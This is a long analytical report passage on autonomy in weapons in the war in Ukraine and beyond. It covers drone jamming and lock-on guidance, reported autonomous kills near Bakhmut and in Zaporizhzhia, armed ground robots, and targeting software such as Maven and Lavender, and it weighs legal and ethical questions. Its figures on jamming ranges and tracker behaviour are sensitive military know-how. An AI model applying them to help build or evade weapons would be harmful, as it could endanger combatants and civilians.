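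Receivers can cope with some noise, for example by hopping between frequencies. If the two transmitters are equally powerful, commands stop getting through when:

distance to jammer < distance to pilot ÷ √(noise-to-signal ratio the receiver tolerates)

A drone whose receiver tolerates a ratio of 400 loses contact with a pilot 5 km away when it comes within 250 m of the jammer, or within 500 m if the pilot is 10 km away. Either way, the pilot loses control near the end of the flight, close to whatever the jammer is protecting.

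Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). She describes portable Russian jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 m around valuable equipment. A drone flying at 100 km an hour covers 250 m in nine seconds. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones too.

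A drone can also lose its link as it dives towards the target. On perfectly flat ground, an antenna 4 m high can reach a drone 49 km away if the drone is 100 m up, but only 14 km away if it is 2 m up. Hills and buildings usually block the signal much sooner. Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, and a truck doing 40 km an hour travels 22 to 33 m in that time.

### How the drone finishes alone

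Terminal guidance lets the pilot choose the target before the link fails. Manufacturers told CSIS that one of the most widely used systems in Ukraine was the VGI-9, which works like this:

1. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN to enable the targeting function, so that enemy soldiers who capture the drone can't use it.
2. The pilot flies to the area by live video, with a signal reading on the screen. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
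3. The pilot looks for a target, checks it in an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen, and locks on.
4. The drone flies itself into the selected point. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example towards thinner armour.

A rival module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. The pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm follows the target through the video while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. Trackers of this kind generally search each new frame for the patch that best matches the target in earlier frames, and the drone turns to keep that patch in the intended position in the frame. The tracker has to keep updating its image of the target as the target grows on the screen, so it can start following something similar instead, for instance if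 the target passes behind a tree.

A pilot can sometimes still intervene after a drone locks onto its target. WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, watched a test in which one of The Fourth Law's drones locked onto an old Lada and dived at it. Because the link was still working, the operator was able to take back control just before impact and save the car for the next test.

CSIS gives several estimates of how often drones succeed:

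| Who or what flies the last stretch | Missions that succeed |
|---|---|
| Typical FPV pilot | 10–15% |
| Highly skilled FPV pilot | 30–50% |
| Pilots in general, in the comparison with AI guidance | 10–20% |
| AI guidance | 70–80% |

The average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the success rate. A 12% success rate requires about eight drones, and a 75% rate requires about 1.3. This fits Bondar's finding that AI-guided missions often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

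The size of the improvement is less certain than the table makes it look. The figures date from 2025 or earlier and come from interviews with people who fly or sell the equipment, not from a trial in which the same pilots attacked the same targets with and without it. Much of the gain comes from replacing mediocre flying. The software succeeds about one and a half to two and a half times as often as a highly skilled pilot. A "hit" means the drone probably strikes the tank or trench somewhere, though not necessarily where it would do the most damage.

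Soldiers can also learn to use the guided drones in half an hour to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice.

Longer lock-on ranges defeat larger jamming zones, but they give the pilot a worse view of the target. Bondar reports that recognition ranges had grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. Suppose the camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, or 32 pixels per degree:

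| Distance at lock-on | Time to impact at 100 km/h | Width of a 7 m tank on screen | Width of a person on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 11 seconds | 43 pixels | 3 pixels |
| 1 km | 36 seconds | 13 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 2 km | 72 seconds | 6 pixels | Half a pixel |

Digital zoom enlarges the pixels without adding detail. With this camera, a pilot who locked on from a kilometre away could perhaps recognise a vehicle but couldn't see who was standing beside it. The pilot would still be choosing the target, but with less information than one who locked on at 300 m. A better lens or a reconnaissance drone already watching the target would help.

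### The fibre-optic alternative

A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming without any of this software. It trails a thin glass fibre from a spool, which carries commands and video as light. Radio noise doesn't affect the fibre, and a hill between pilot and drone doesn't block the signal. The pilot gets a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at any time.

The spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and the drone can't fly further than the length of the fibre. But Ukraine has bought fibre-optic drones in quickly growing numbers. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* reports that the Defence Ministry delivered 92% of the 2025 total in less than four months of 2026, nearly three times the previous year's pace. The ministry also had to change how it bought them because the prices of key components were fluctuating sharply.

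Drones controlled by cable weaken the claim that jamming forces armies to give up human control. Within the cable's range, a pilot can keep flying the drone despite jamming. Every drone still needs a trained pilot, though, and a shortage of pilots is a separate argument for autonomy.

### When software finds the target

Automatic target recognition automates the beginning of the targeting cycle, while terminal guidance automates the end. The software scans the image for objects, classifies each one, such as a truck or a person, and tracks it. Some drones use it only to help a pilot choose a target, while others may be able to attack whatever they have classified.

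The Ukrainian company ZIR System makes a camera and computer about the size of a bar of soap that fits many types of drone. According to CSIS, it can recognise infantry, artillery, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, and lock on to them from a kilometre away. Its autopilot lets a crew upload a mission to find and destroy targets within a zone, with no communication during the flight. (The list of recognisable objects doesn't reveal which of them a drone would attack. Software has to recognise civilian cars in order to avoid them as well as to hit them.)

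The Fourth Law plans to reach full autonomy in five stages: lock-on, automatic bomb release, automatic target recognition, navigation without GPS, and automatic take-off and landing. With all five, a pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on the map.

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency claimed that a Russian drone, the V2U, can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Russian forces were using the drone mainly around Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine. It carries a Chinese minicomputer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a module for running AI software on small machines. According to Kohanets, in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, it finds its way by comparing the view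 from its camera with stored photographs of the terrain.

American Tomahawk missiles were already matching the ground to stored pictures in the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons. Choosing a target would be a bigger step, and the evidence that the V2U does so is weaker. A camera and a Jetson make it possible, but the trade site Calibre Defence cautioned that the drone's real ability depends on how well its makers trained the software. The intelligence agency had examined captured drones, so its list of parts is good evidence, but its description of how they choose targets comes from one side in the war, and the parts alone can't confirm it.

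### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

The best-known claim that Ukraine has used such a weapon against people comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker and senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that he had described a test from two years earlier. He spoke at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). He said ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" flew to a part of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and attacked whatever their software found there. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. The drones reportedly had no video feed or any other link to their crew.

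Nobody watched the attack through the drones' cameras. Pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", and the team concluded that the ten quadcopters had hit them. That inference is reasonable if the soldiers were alive shortly before the test and nothing else was firing at the area, but this part of the front was heavily contested, and shells or other drones could also have killed them.

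The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, calls this the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing human deaths in combat. "Confirmed" is too strong, because the claim originates with Kokhanovskyy and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, as Gerald Mako notes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy sells drones and wants looser rules for them, but he was describing his own side's conduct, which makes his account better evidence than the UN panel's vague paragraph about the Kargu-2 in Libya.

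Even if the account is accurate, the test was not an obvious military success. If each of the three targets took one drone, at most three of the ten drones hit, far below the success rate that Bondar reported for guided drones. Some of the ten may have found nothing to attack. The test was too small and too poorly recorded to prove that keeping humans in the loop is more effective, although one academic told New Scientist that it must have shown this.

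The crew chose the place and time of the attack, but not the soldiers or the truck. To respect the rule of distinction in a mode that attacks everything, the crew would have to know that the area held no civilians and no surrendering or badly wounded soldiers. Knowing this at a front line without a camera feed seems nearly impossible.

Kokhanovskyy presented the test as an exception, and AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that his company has not repeated it. A Ukrainian commander told New Scientist that his unit uses only semi-autonomous tools, so a person picks the target and starts the attack. According to a summary of his remarks on the website AI Directory, he also cited Ukraine's commitment to the law of war. He could speak only for his own unit, but CSIS had found the same practice more widely in 2025. Bondar even wrote that full autonomy was not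 yet present on the battlefield, so she either had not heard of the test or did not count a single trial.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone called a Molniya flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, but failed to clear a nearby building and exploded. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, says that it crashed into a wall and its debris killed three civilians. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

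The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had been flying without a human operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings of the Ukrainian officials and investigators who examined wreckage from this attack and others:

- The drones had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.
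- Each drone that the investigators opened contained a Jetson Orin minicomputer.
- Nobody had encrypted the computer in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. Experts found stored images of the terrain and code that showed what kinds of target the software had learned to recognise and attack.

The missing antennas are weak evidence on their own, since a fibre-optic drone doesn't need them either. The code is better evidence, and together with the terrain images it makes a strong case that the drone could navigate by itself and pick out an object when it arrived. But the experts who read the code work for or with one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed modules inside two other drones, and the published pictures did not include the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product. According to The Insider's *Ukraine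 documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the company denied selling the modules in Russia but said that resellers offer them widely.

Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. It is less clear how much of the targeting was autonomous. According to the Ukrainian account, the drone's operators selected this petrol station before launch. The software was then supposed to choose the exact point of impact, probably a propane tank, because its makers had trained it to recognise those.

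Under the Pentagon's definitions, which don't bind Russia, the drone could be classified as either semi-autonomous or autonomous. The tanks at one station might count as a "specific target group" that the operators had selected, which would make it semi-autonomous. If it would have attacked any propane tank it came across after drifting off course, it was an autonomous weapon. In either case, the human was out of the loop after launch, because nobody could see who was at the station or call off the attack.

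In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) uses the case to argue that the law leaves a gap. He asks who intended these deaths when the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The question fits the Bakhmut test better than the Zaporizhzhia attack, where the operators had also selected a place, and people are likely to be near a petrol station in a city. If the station was a civilian object, sending the drone there was unlawful whatever the software did next. If it was supplying Ukrainian forces with fuel, it could have been a lawful target, but the attackers would still have had to weigh the likely harm to civilians.

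Poor navigation seems to have caused the crash, rather than the software choosing the wrong target. A remote pilot might have steered around the building, or might have hit the propane tanks and killed more people. The case is still good evidence that Russia uses weapons that nobody can stop after launch, and that civilians have died as a result.

### Ukraine's rule and the argument from survival

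Ukraine prohibits fully autonomous attacks, but sources describe the rule differently. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026), Defence Ministry rules require a human to verify the target in the final stages of interception. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on using any AI in the final stage. That can't be literally right, because Ukraine openly buys terminal guidance, which uses AI in the final stage.

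Even the requirement to verify the target needs interpretation. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can verify the target after lock-on, so these drones can meet the requirement only if a check at lock-on is enough. At a range of 2 km, that check comes more than a minute before impact. Ukraine also has no official policy framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons, and Bondar found no definition of such weapons in its laws or policies. Without a definition, a rule against full autonomy is hard to enforce.

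One argument for loosening the rule is that Russia has far more soldiers. The officials Bondar interviewed wanted machines to replace Ukrainians in direct combat wherever possible, which she describes as an "existential necessity". In September 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reported a warning from the military that faster innovation, including in AI and autonomous systems, was crucial for survival. Russia is also testing its own systems, so restraint by Ukraine alone would not keep autonomous weapons off the battlefield.

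Kokhanovskyy is among those who want the rules changed. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Officials at the press event in June said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

The argument from survival is strong for interceptors. They attack other drones, which usually have nobody aboard and may be seconds away from killing people, so their automatic mode is similar to a Phalanx gun's. Falling wreckage and the chance of hitting friendly aircraft are still risks. The argument is also good for terminal guidance, which helps outnumbered soldiers hit targets that a person has chosen.

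The case for autonomy is much weaker for drones that hunt people. Such drones would save pilots' time and could work beyond the reach of any cable or radio, but Ukraine has other ways to save pilots' time. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which one operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes for a group of cargo drones and flies them there without GPS. The operator takes manual control only in the last minutes of each mission. One battalion using the system doubled its deliveries within a month. An attack version would need a reliable link at the end of the flight, where jamming is worst, but the operator could lock on to a target before losing the link. Ukraine would then save much of the same labour while a person still chose what to attack.

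Critics doubt that such compromises will last. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will end human targeting entirely. The growth of recognition ranges and The Fourth Law's plan give her some support, since each stage makes the next one easier. The spread of fibre-optic drones is evidence against her view, since these drones keep the pilot in control and soldiers adopted them because they worked.

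Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is already an illusion, because operators face pressure to defer to a faster machine. This automation bias is most likely when software suggests targets. A pilot who finds a truck on the screen and locks on to it has no recommendation to defer to. Hoskins still accepts that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible".

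Self-guiding drones can also make an attack harder to check afterwards. Ukraine's defence minister said that the country's FPV and bomber drones made 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, all confirmed by video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). Such video lets a commander, and perhaps one day a court, see what the pilot saw. A drone that sends nothing back before it blows itself up leaves no such record. Mako and Castellanos-Jankiewicz both warn that violations would become harder to prove.

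Investigators can sometimes recover part of the record from wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, but they could read that module only because the Russians had not encrypted it and enough of it survived. Ukrainian manufacturers encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, and the encryption would also keep out independent investigators. Ukraine could reduce this problem if, for every drone that can select targets, it required the manufacturer to keep a copy of the software and the crew to log the mission they loaded.

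### Numbers and approvals in late 2026

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it acquired that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense in March 2025 that the actual total might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance.

It is unclear how close Ukraine came. Its armed forces obtained three million FPV drones in 2025 (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*, 2025), so half would have been 1.5 million. One manufacturer, NORDA Dynamics, has reportedly delivered more than 50,000 lock-on modules, enough for fewer than 2% of a year's FPV drones, but it has several competitors. Ukraine does not appear to have published a total for 2026. The true share is probably well above the 0.5% of 2024, but any more exact figure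 would be a guess. A count of AI modules would also mostly measure terminal guidance, not the ability to search for targets.

In ordinary FPV attacks, the pilot or another member of the unit picks the target, sometimes within seconds of first seeing it. Strikes deep inside Russia involve many more people. An operator of the Lyutyi, a long-range Ukrainian drone, told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan with satellite images, air defence positions and a minute-by-minute schedule. He doesn't know the people who write it. The drone flies parts of the route by itself, often through more than a thousand waypoints, but in 2025 its operators still flew most of the final approach by hand. Analysts therefore make much of the decision hours or days earlier, with far more information and time than an FPV pilot has.

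Both armies are now testing drones that pick the final target without a person. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, by then Ukraine's former defence minister, told The New York Times in July that Ukraine was testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests. They seem to conflict with the ministry's rule, unless a person verifies each target before the drone attacks or the government has made an exception for trials.

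## Armed ground robots in Syria and Ukraine, 2018–2026

Armed ground robots have spread in the war in Ukraine, but they are far less autonomous than some of the aerial drones used there. People still drive the ground robots most of the time and, as far as is known, fire all of their weapons. Some aerial drones can fly their last kilometre without a pilot, and a few have reportedly chosen their own targets.

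### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9 is the size of a small tank, far larger than SWORDS. It carries a 30 mm cannon, machine guns and anti-tank missiles, and an operator controls it by radio. Its designers planned for the operator to be up to 3 km away, or 6 km when several robots worked as a team.

Russia tried the robot in combat in Syria. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at one of the Russian defence ministry's own institutes, described the results at a conference in St Petersburg. As Bendett (2018) recounts in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, operators could control the Uran-9 from only 300 to 500 metres away among low buildings, at most a sixth of the planned range. They lost control for up to a minute on 17 occasions and for up to an hour and a half on two more. (Without the total hours of operation, it is impossible to say how often that was.)

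The robot also had problems with its sensors and weapons. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* lists six delays and one complete failure of the cannon. The sensors could not identify targets more than 2 km away, and the device for spotting enemy optics produced false signals. Like SWORDS, the Uran-9 could fire only when stationary, because nothing stabilized its weapons and sights. An English version of the fault list on the blog btvtinfo (2019) adds eight faults in the missile-launch circuits and two failures of the thermal sight. The gunners' screens showed a low-resolution, monochrome picture.

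A human was in the loop for every shot, but the operator had a poor picture and an unreliable radio, and in a town had to stay within a few hundred metres of the fighting. Anisimov warned that operators at a safe distance may struggle to understand what is happening around the robot, and listed telling friend from foe as an unsolved problem.

He concluded that such robots would be unable to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years. Until then, he thought armies should use them for single attacks on fixed, well-defended positions, with other troops alongside and repair crews nearby. Bendett qualified the account with "if true", but a ministry researcher had little reason to invent faults in a Russian weapon. Military Periscope (2019) reported that the military accepted the Uran-9 into service anyway in January 2019.

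### The assault near Lyptsi

Ukraine soon used ground robots much as Anisimov had proposed. In early December 2024, the Khartiia Brigade of its National Guard attacked a fortified Russian position near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only machines. The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) draws on interviews with officers who took part.

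Fewer than 100 soldiers, including planners and support staff, launched about 30 ground and aerial drones, or roughly three people per machine. Each machine had its own pilot because the brigade used no swarm software. Several ground robots carried machine guns, and others carried explosives to detonate at the Russian position. The aircraft included FPV drones, one of them with an assault rifle, and large multicopters that dropped munitions. The article also mentions dozens of surveillance drones, so the figure of 30 probably covers only the machines that attacked.

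The pilots sat in different places and followed the battle on a shared video feed. They presumably fired the weapons too, since no software coordinated the attack. The military said that careful planning had prevented any losses to jamming, but it would not disclose how the pilots communicated with the machines, so this claim is hard to assess.

The brigade rehearsed three times and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours before the attack. The planners worried that the Russians would spot the robots early and set off their explosives, destroying the whole force. The attack took one or two hours. One robot got stuck in mud and had to be recovered later.

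Machines carried out the assault, and infantry then moved in and secured the position. The account comes from the brigade, which had a strong interest in publicising a success. But the brigade also admitted that its own officers had expected the attack to fail.

### Surrender to a robot

On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its ground drones. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* reports that the soldiers' position had already withstood two attacks by neighbouring units. A press article that adamfoxie (2026) reposted in *Shorts on Troops Ukraine is Turning To Robots to Help Out* adds that the Ukrainian army had lost soldiers trying to storm a trench, apparently at the same position.

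The brigade first hit the fortifications with FPV drones and with ground robots carrying anti-tank mines. As another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the soldiers inside wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender. An aerial drone spotted the message, and the crew did not detonate the robot. Aerial drones then guided the two survivors to Ukrainian lines. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that infantry entered only after the surrender. The brigade has not said how many robots or operators it used, or how it kept in contact with the robots.

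In this case, people had the information and the time to respect the surrender, as the law of war requires. The robot's low speed probably helped. At 5 km an hour, a robot takes 36 seconds to cover 50 metres, long enough for somebody to read a sign and call off the attack, while an FPV drone at 100 km an hour takes under two seconds. A weapon that attacked whatever its software found, like the quadcopters reportedly tested near Bakhmut, would have needed software that could recognise the cardboard sign as a surrender.

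### A machine gun at a crossroads

In 2025, the same brigade's NC13 unit defended ground for 45 days with a single robot, a Droid TW 12.7. This tracked vehicle, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid, carries a heavy Browning machine gun on a remote-controlled turret. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (2025) gives its price as $26,000 to $29,000 and its capacity as 300 rounds, which is 36 seconds of continuous fire at about 500 rounds a minute.

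Aerial drones watched the area continuously and sent back what they saw. Once somebody had confirmed a threat, the operator, some 10 km away, received a signal and fired the gun, a spokesperson told Washington Technology for *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The operator therefore depended on other people to find and identify most targets, as the captain of the Vincennes depended on his crew, although the operator, unlike the captain, could also look at the target.

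Operators controlled the robot over a radio link, which DevDroid says has a range of up to 15 miles. Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off* reports that the robot can use AI to set its own course, but that it is unclear to what extent it can navigate or fight by itself. Nothing in the unit's account suggests that software chose a target.

Headlines about a robot that held a position alone for 45 days exaggerate a little. The unit's commander told Business Insider that it worked at several positions and left every two days for maintenance, which took four hours at first and two once spare batteries were used. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* instead describes it withdrawing to cover every evening. The date is also uncertain. Business Insider puts the mission in December, but Euromaidan Press had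 already reported it on 20 November, and Washington Technology dates it to the summer.

The Ukrainian army says the robot stopped every attempted breakthrough without a Ukrainian casualty. It has not published the number or size of the attacks. Still, a robot that fought for weeks did more than the single attacks Anisimov thought possible in his forecast only seven years earlier. Aerial surveillance probably explains much of the difference, because the Droid's operator didn't have to rely on a camera near the ground.

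### Thousands of robots, mostly carrying supplies

Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry figures in Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). American bomb-disposal robots carried out about as many in Iraq in all of 2006. Ukrainian robots completed about 171,000 missions in the first ten months of 2026.

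Most of these robots were not fighting. The ministry describes the October missions as logistics and evacuation. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) also lists attacks, reconnaissance and mine-laying among the robots' jobs, but says the vast majority of missions are simple supply runs. Russian FPV drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. Units earn points towards new equipment for each successful mission, so they have a reason to log as many as they can, though officials verify the claims.

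24 Канал's *Более 16 600 миссий за июнь* (2026) reported that by July the ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots. Far fewer may have been delivered. Ukraine does not appear to have published what share of its robots carry weapons, and that share can't be calculated from the mission totals, because a supply robot may make several trips while an armed robot waits at a crossroads.

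Robot attacks have continued nonetheless. On 13 April 2026, Ukraine's presidential office announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry or losses, according to UNITED24 Media. In November, Russian Telegram channels described an assault near Lyman by 28 armed robots. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists them: 18 with two anti-tank launchers each, eight with explosives to detonate on arrival, and two with automatic grenade launchers. The channels say Russian forces repelled the attack, and they could have inflated the number of robots to make that more impressive, so their count is weak evidence of the force's size.

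Russia also uses ground robots in large numbers, though Ukrainian counts of its losses don't agree. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but the Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally, which goes back to 2022, stood at only 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026). The larger count may include damaged robots and the smaller only destroyed ones.

### Why the ground is harder than the air

An aerial drone flies through mostly empty space. A ground robot has to find a way through mud, rubble, craters and trees, and a hole is especially hard to see from a low camera. For a hole of a given width, seen from a given height:

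visible angle in radians ≈ camera height × width of hole ÷ distance²

In the image from a ground robot's camera mounted 1 m above the ground, with 32 pixels per degree, a hole half a metre across would appear about nine pixels high at a distance of 10 m but only two at 20 m. If the same camera were on a drone 50 m overhead, the hole would appear 18 pixels wide. Grass can hide the hole from the ground robot completely. A Ukrainian official told Washington Technology that ground missions are much harder to plan and carry out than flights, and that it is a mistake to think any drone pilot can run one.

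Radio also works less well near the ground. With the operator's antenna at 4 m and the robot's at 1 m, the horizon is only about 12 km away on flat land. Well before that, the signal reflected off the ground cancels much of the direct one. The strength of the received signal then falls with roughly the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth of the signal instead of a quarter. Houses and hills weaken it further, as the Uran-9's operators found. A relay on an aerial drone can help.

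A poor radio link is a weaker reason for autonomy in ground robots than in FPV drones. When the signal is lost, aerial drones crash, while ground robots stop and wait for it to return, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys ground kamikaze drones in combat for first time near Lyman*. The contrast is not quite that sharp, because some aerial drones can hover or fly on, and a stationary robot is an easy target. Terminal guidance is also easier in the air, where the last kilometre takes well under a minute. A robot at walking pace needs 12 minutes, during which the target can leave or somebody else can arrive.

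Choosing targets would also be harder for software on the ground than in the air. From a metre up, only the helmet of a soldier behind a wall may be visible. The robot may be defending a crossroads that its own side's infantry and wounded also use. A robot with 300 rounds could repeat a mistake, whereas an FPV drone destroys itself when it hits the wrong target. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill, because children and elderly people still live where the army is fighting.

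| Function | Armed ground robots in Ukraine | FPV and other small attack drones |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Mostly steered by an operator; software can drive some routes | Mostly flown by a pilot; some navigate by themselves |
| Response to a lost link | Stop and wait | Crash, hold course or finish the attack, depending on equipment |
| Finding targets | Mostly crews of aerial drones | Pilot, sometimes with recognition software |
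| Choosing a target | A person | Usually a person; software in a few reported tests |
| Final attack | Operator fires or detonates | Pilot, or terminal guidance after lock-on |

On the ground, automation has advanced most in driving. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reported in November that a robot had driven itself almost 20 km. Soldiers had scanned the route beforehand, and the crew could watch for mines and Russian drones instead of steering. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* called the mission a world first. Days later, the manufacturer Tencore claimed another world first, for a 17-hour front-line route completed by the Achilles brigade's robots. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, points out that in an interview published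 on 11 November, the company had called its own first combat mission, in the summer, only "maybe" the world's first.

Scanning a route in advance suits a supply road that robots use every day. It is much less useful for an assault, because soldiers can't easily scan the ground in front of an enemy trench, and shelling may change that ground before the robot arrives. Transport robots will therefore probably drive themselves well before armed ones do.

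Automated driving could still affect who decides to fire. Washington Technology expects that one soldier might eventually control several robots on different missions. Ukrainian officials insist that people will remain part of the decision, but an operator responsible for four guns has less time to study each target than an operator responsible for one. If the army keeps one operator per gun, automated driving would give that operator more time to study targets.

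## Software that proposes targets, 2017–2026

Some military software searches surveillance data and proposes people, vehicles or buildings to attack. It is separate from any weapon, and officers decide whether to send an aircraft or a missile. This keeps a human in the loop for every strike, but the approval may involve very little judgment if the officer knows only what the software displays and looks at it for less than half a minute.

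### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

The best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which puts information from many sources on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it from 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* An attack can go like this:

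1. Image-recognition software finds possible targets in drone or satellite pictures and draws a yellow box around each.
2. A person confirms or corrects the software's label.
3. When a user selects a target, another algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user picks one, orders the strike in the same program and watches the result.

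People used to copy this information between eight or nine separate systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a celebrated team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The Pentagon has since added large language models to Maven, including Anthropic's Claude, which let analysts ask questions in plain English, look for patterns in thousands of detections and get suggestions about what to do next. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, up from 20,000 in May 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a program of record, the regular budget status that SWORDS and MAARS never got.

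Maven's accuracy is less clear. Air Force Times puts it at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises, but if its accuracy were near 60%, a user who confirmed labels quickly would still pass on many mistakes.

One early strike shows how the software can influence a person's decision. In 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The commander made the decision to attack, but might not have considered it if Maven had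 not detected the vehicle.

Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces began using it in December 2017. This finding is weak evidence that Maven caused harm, because the military has not disclosed which strikes involved Maven.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used similar software in Gaza since at least 2021, including in the war that began in October 2023. One program, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings as targets. The Israeli military said Gospel helped find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

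Lavender proposes people as targets. Almost everything known about it comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war.

The officers said that engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then looked for those members' characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave nearly every person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, which does not name Lavender, lists features that such a machine could use: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses.

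Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. Commanders could move the threshold, and one officer said they lowered it on days when they ran short of targets. The list reportedly held 37,000 names at its peak.

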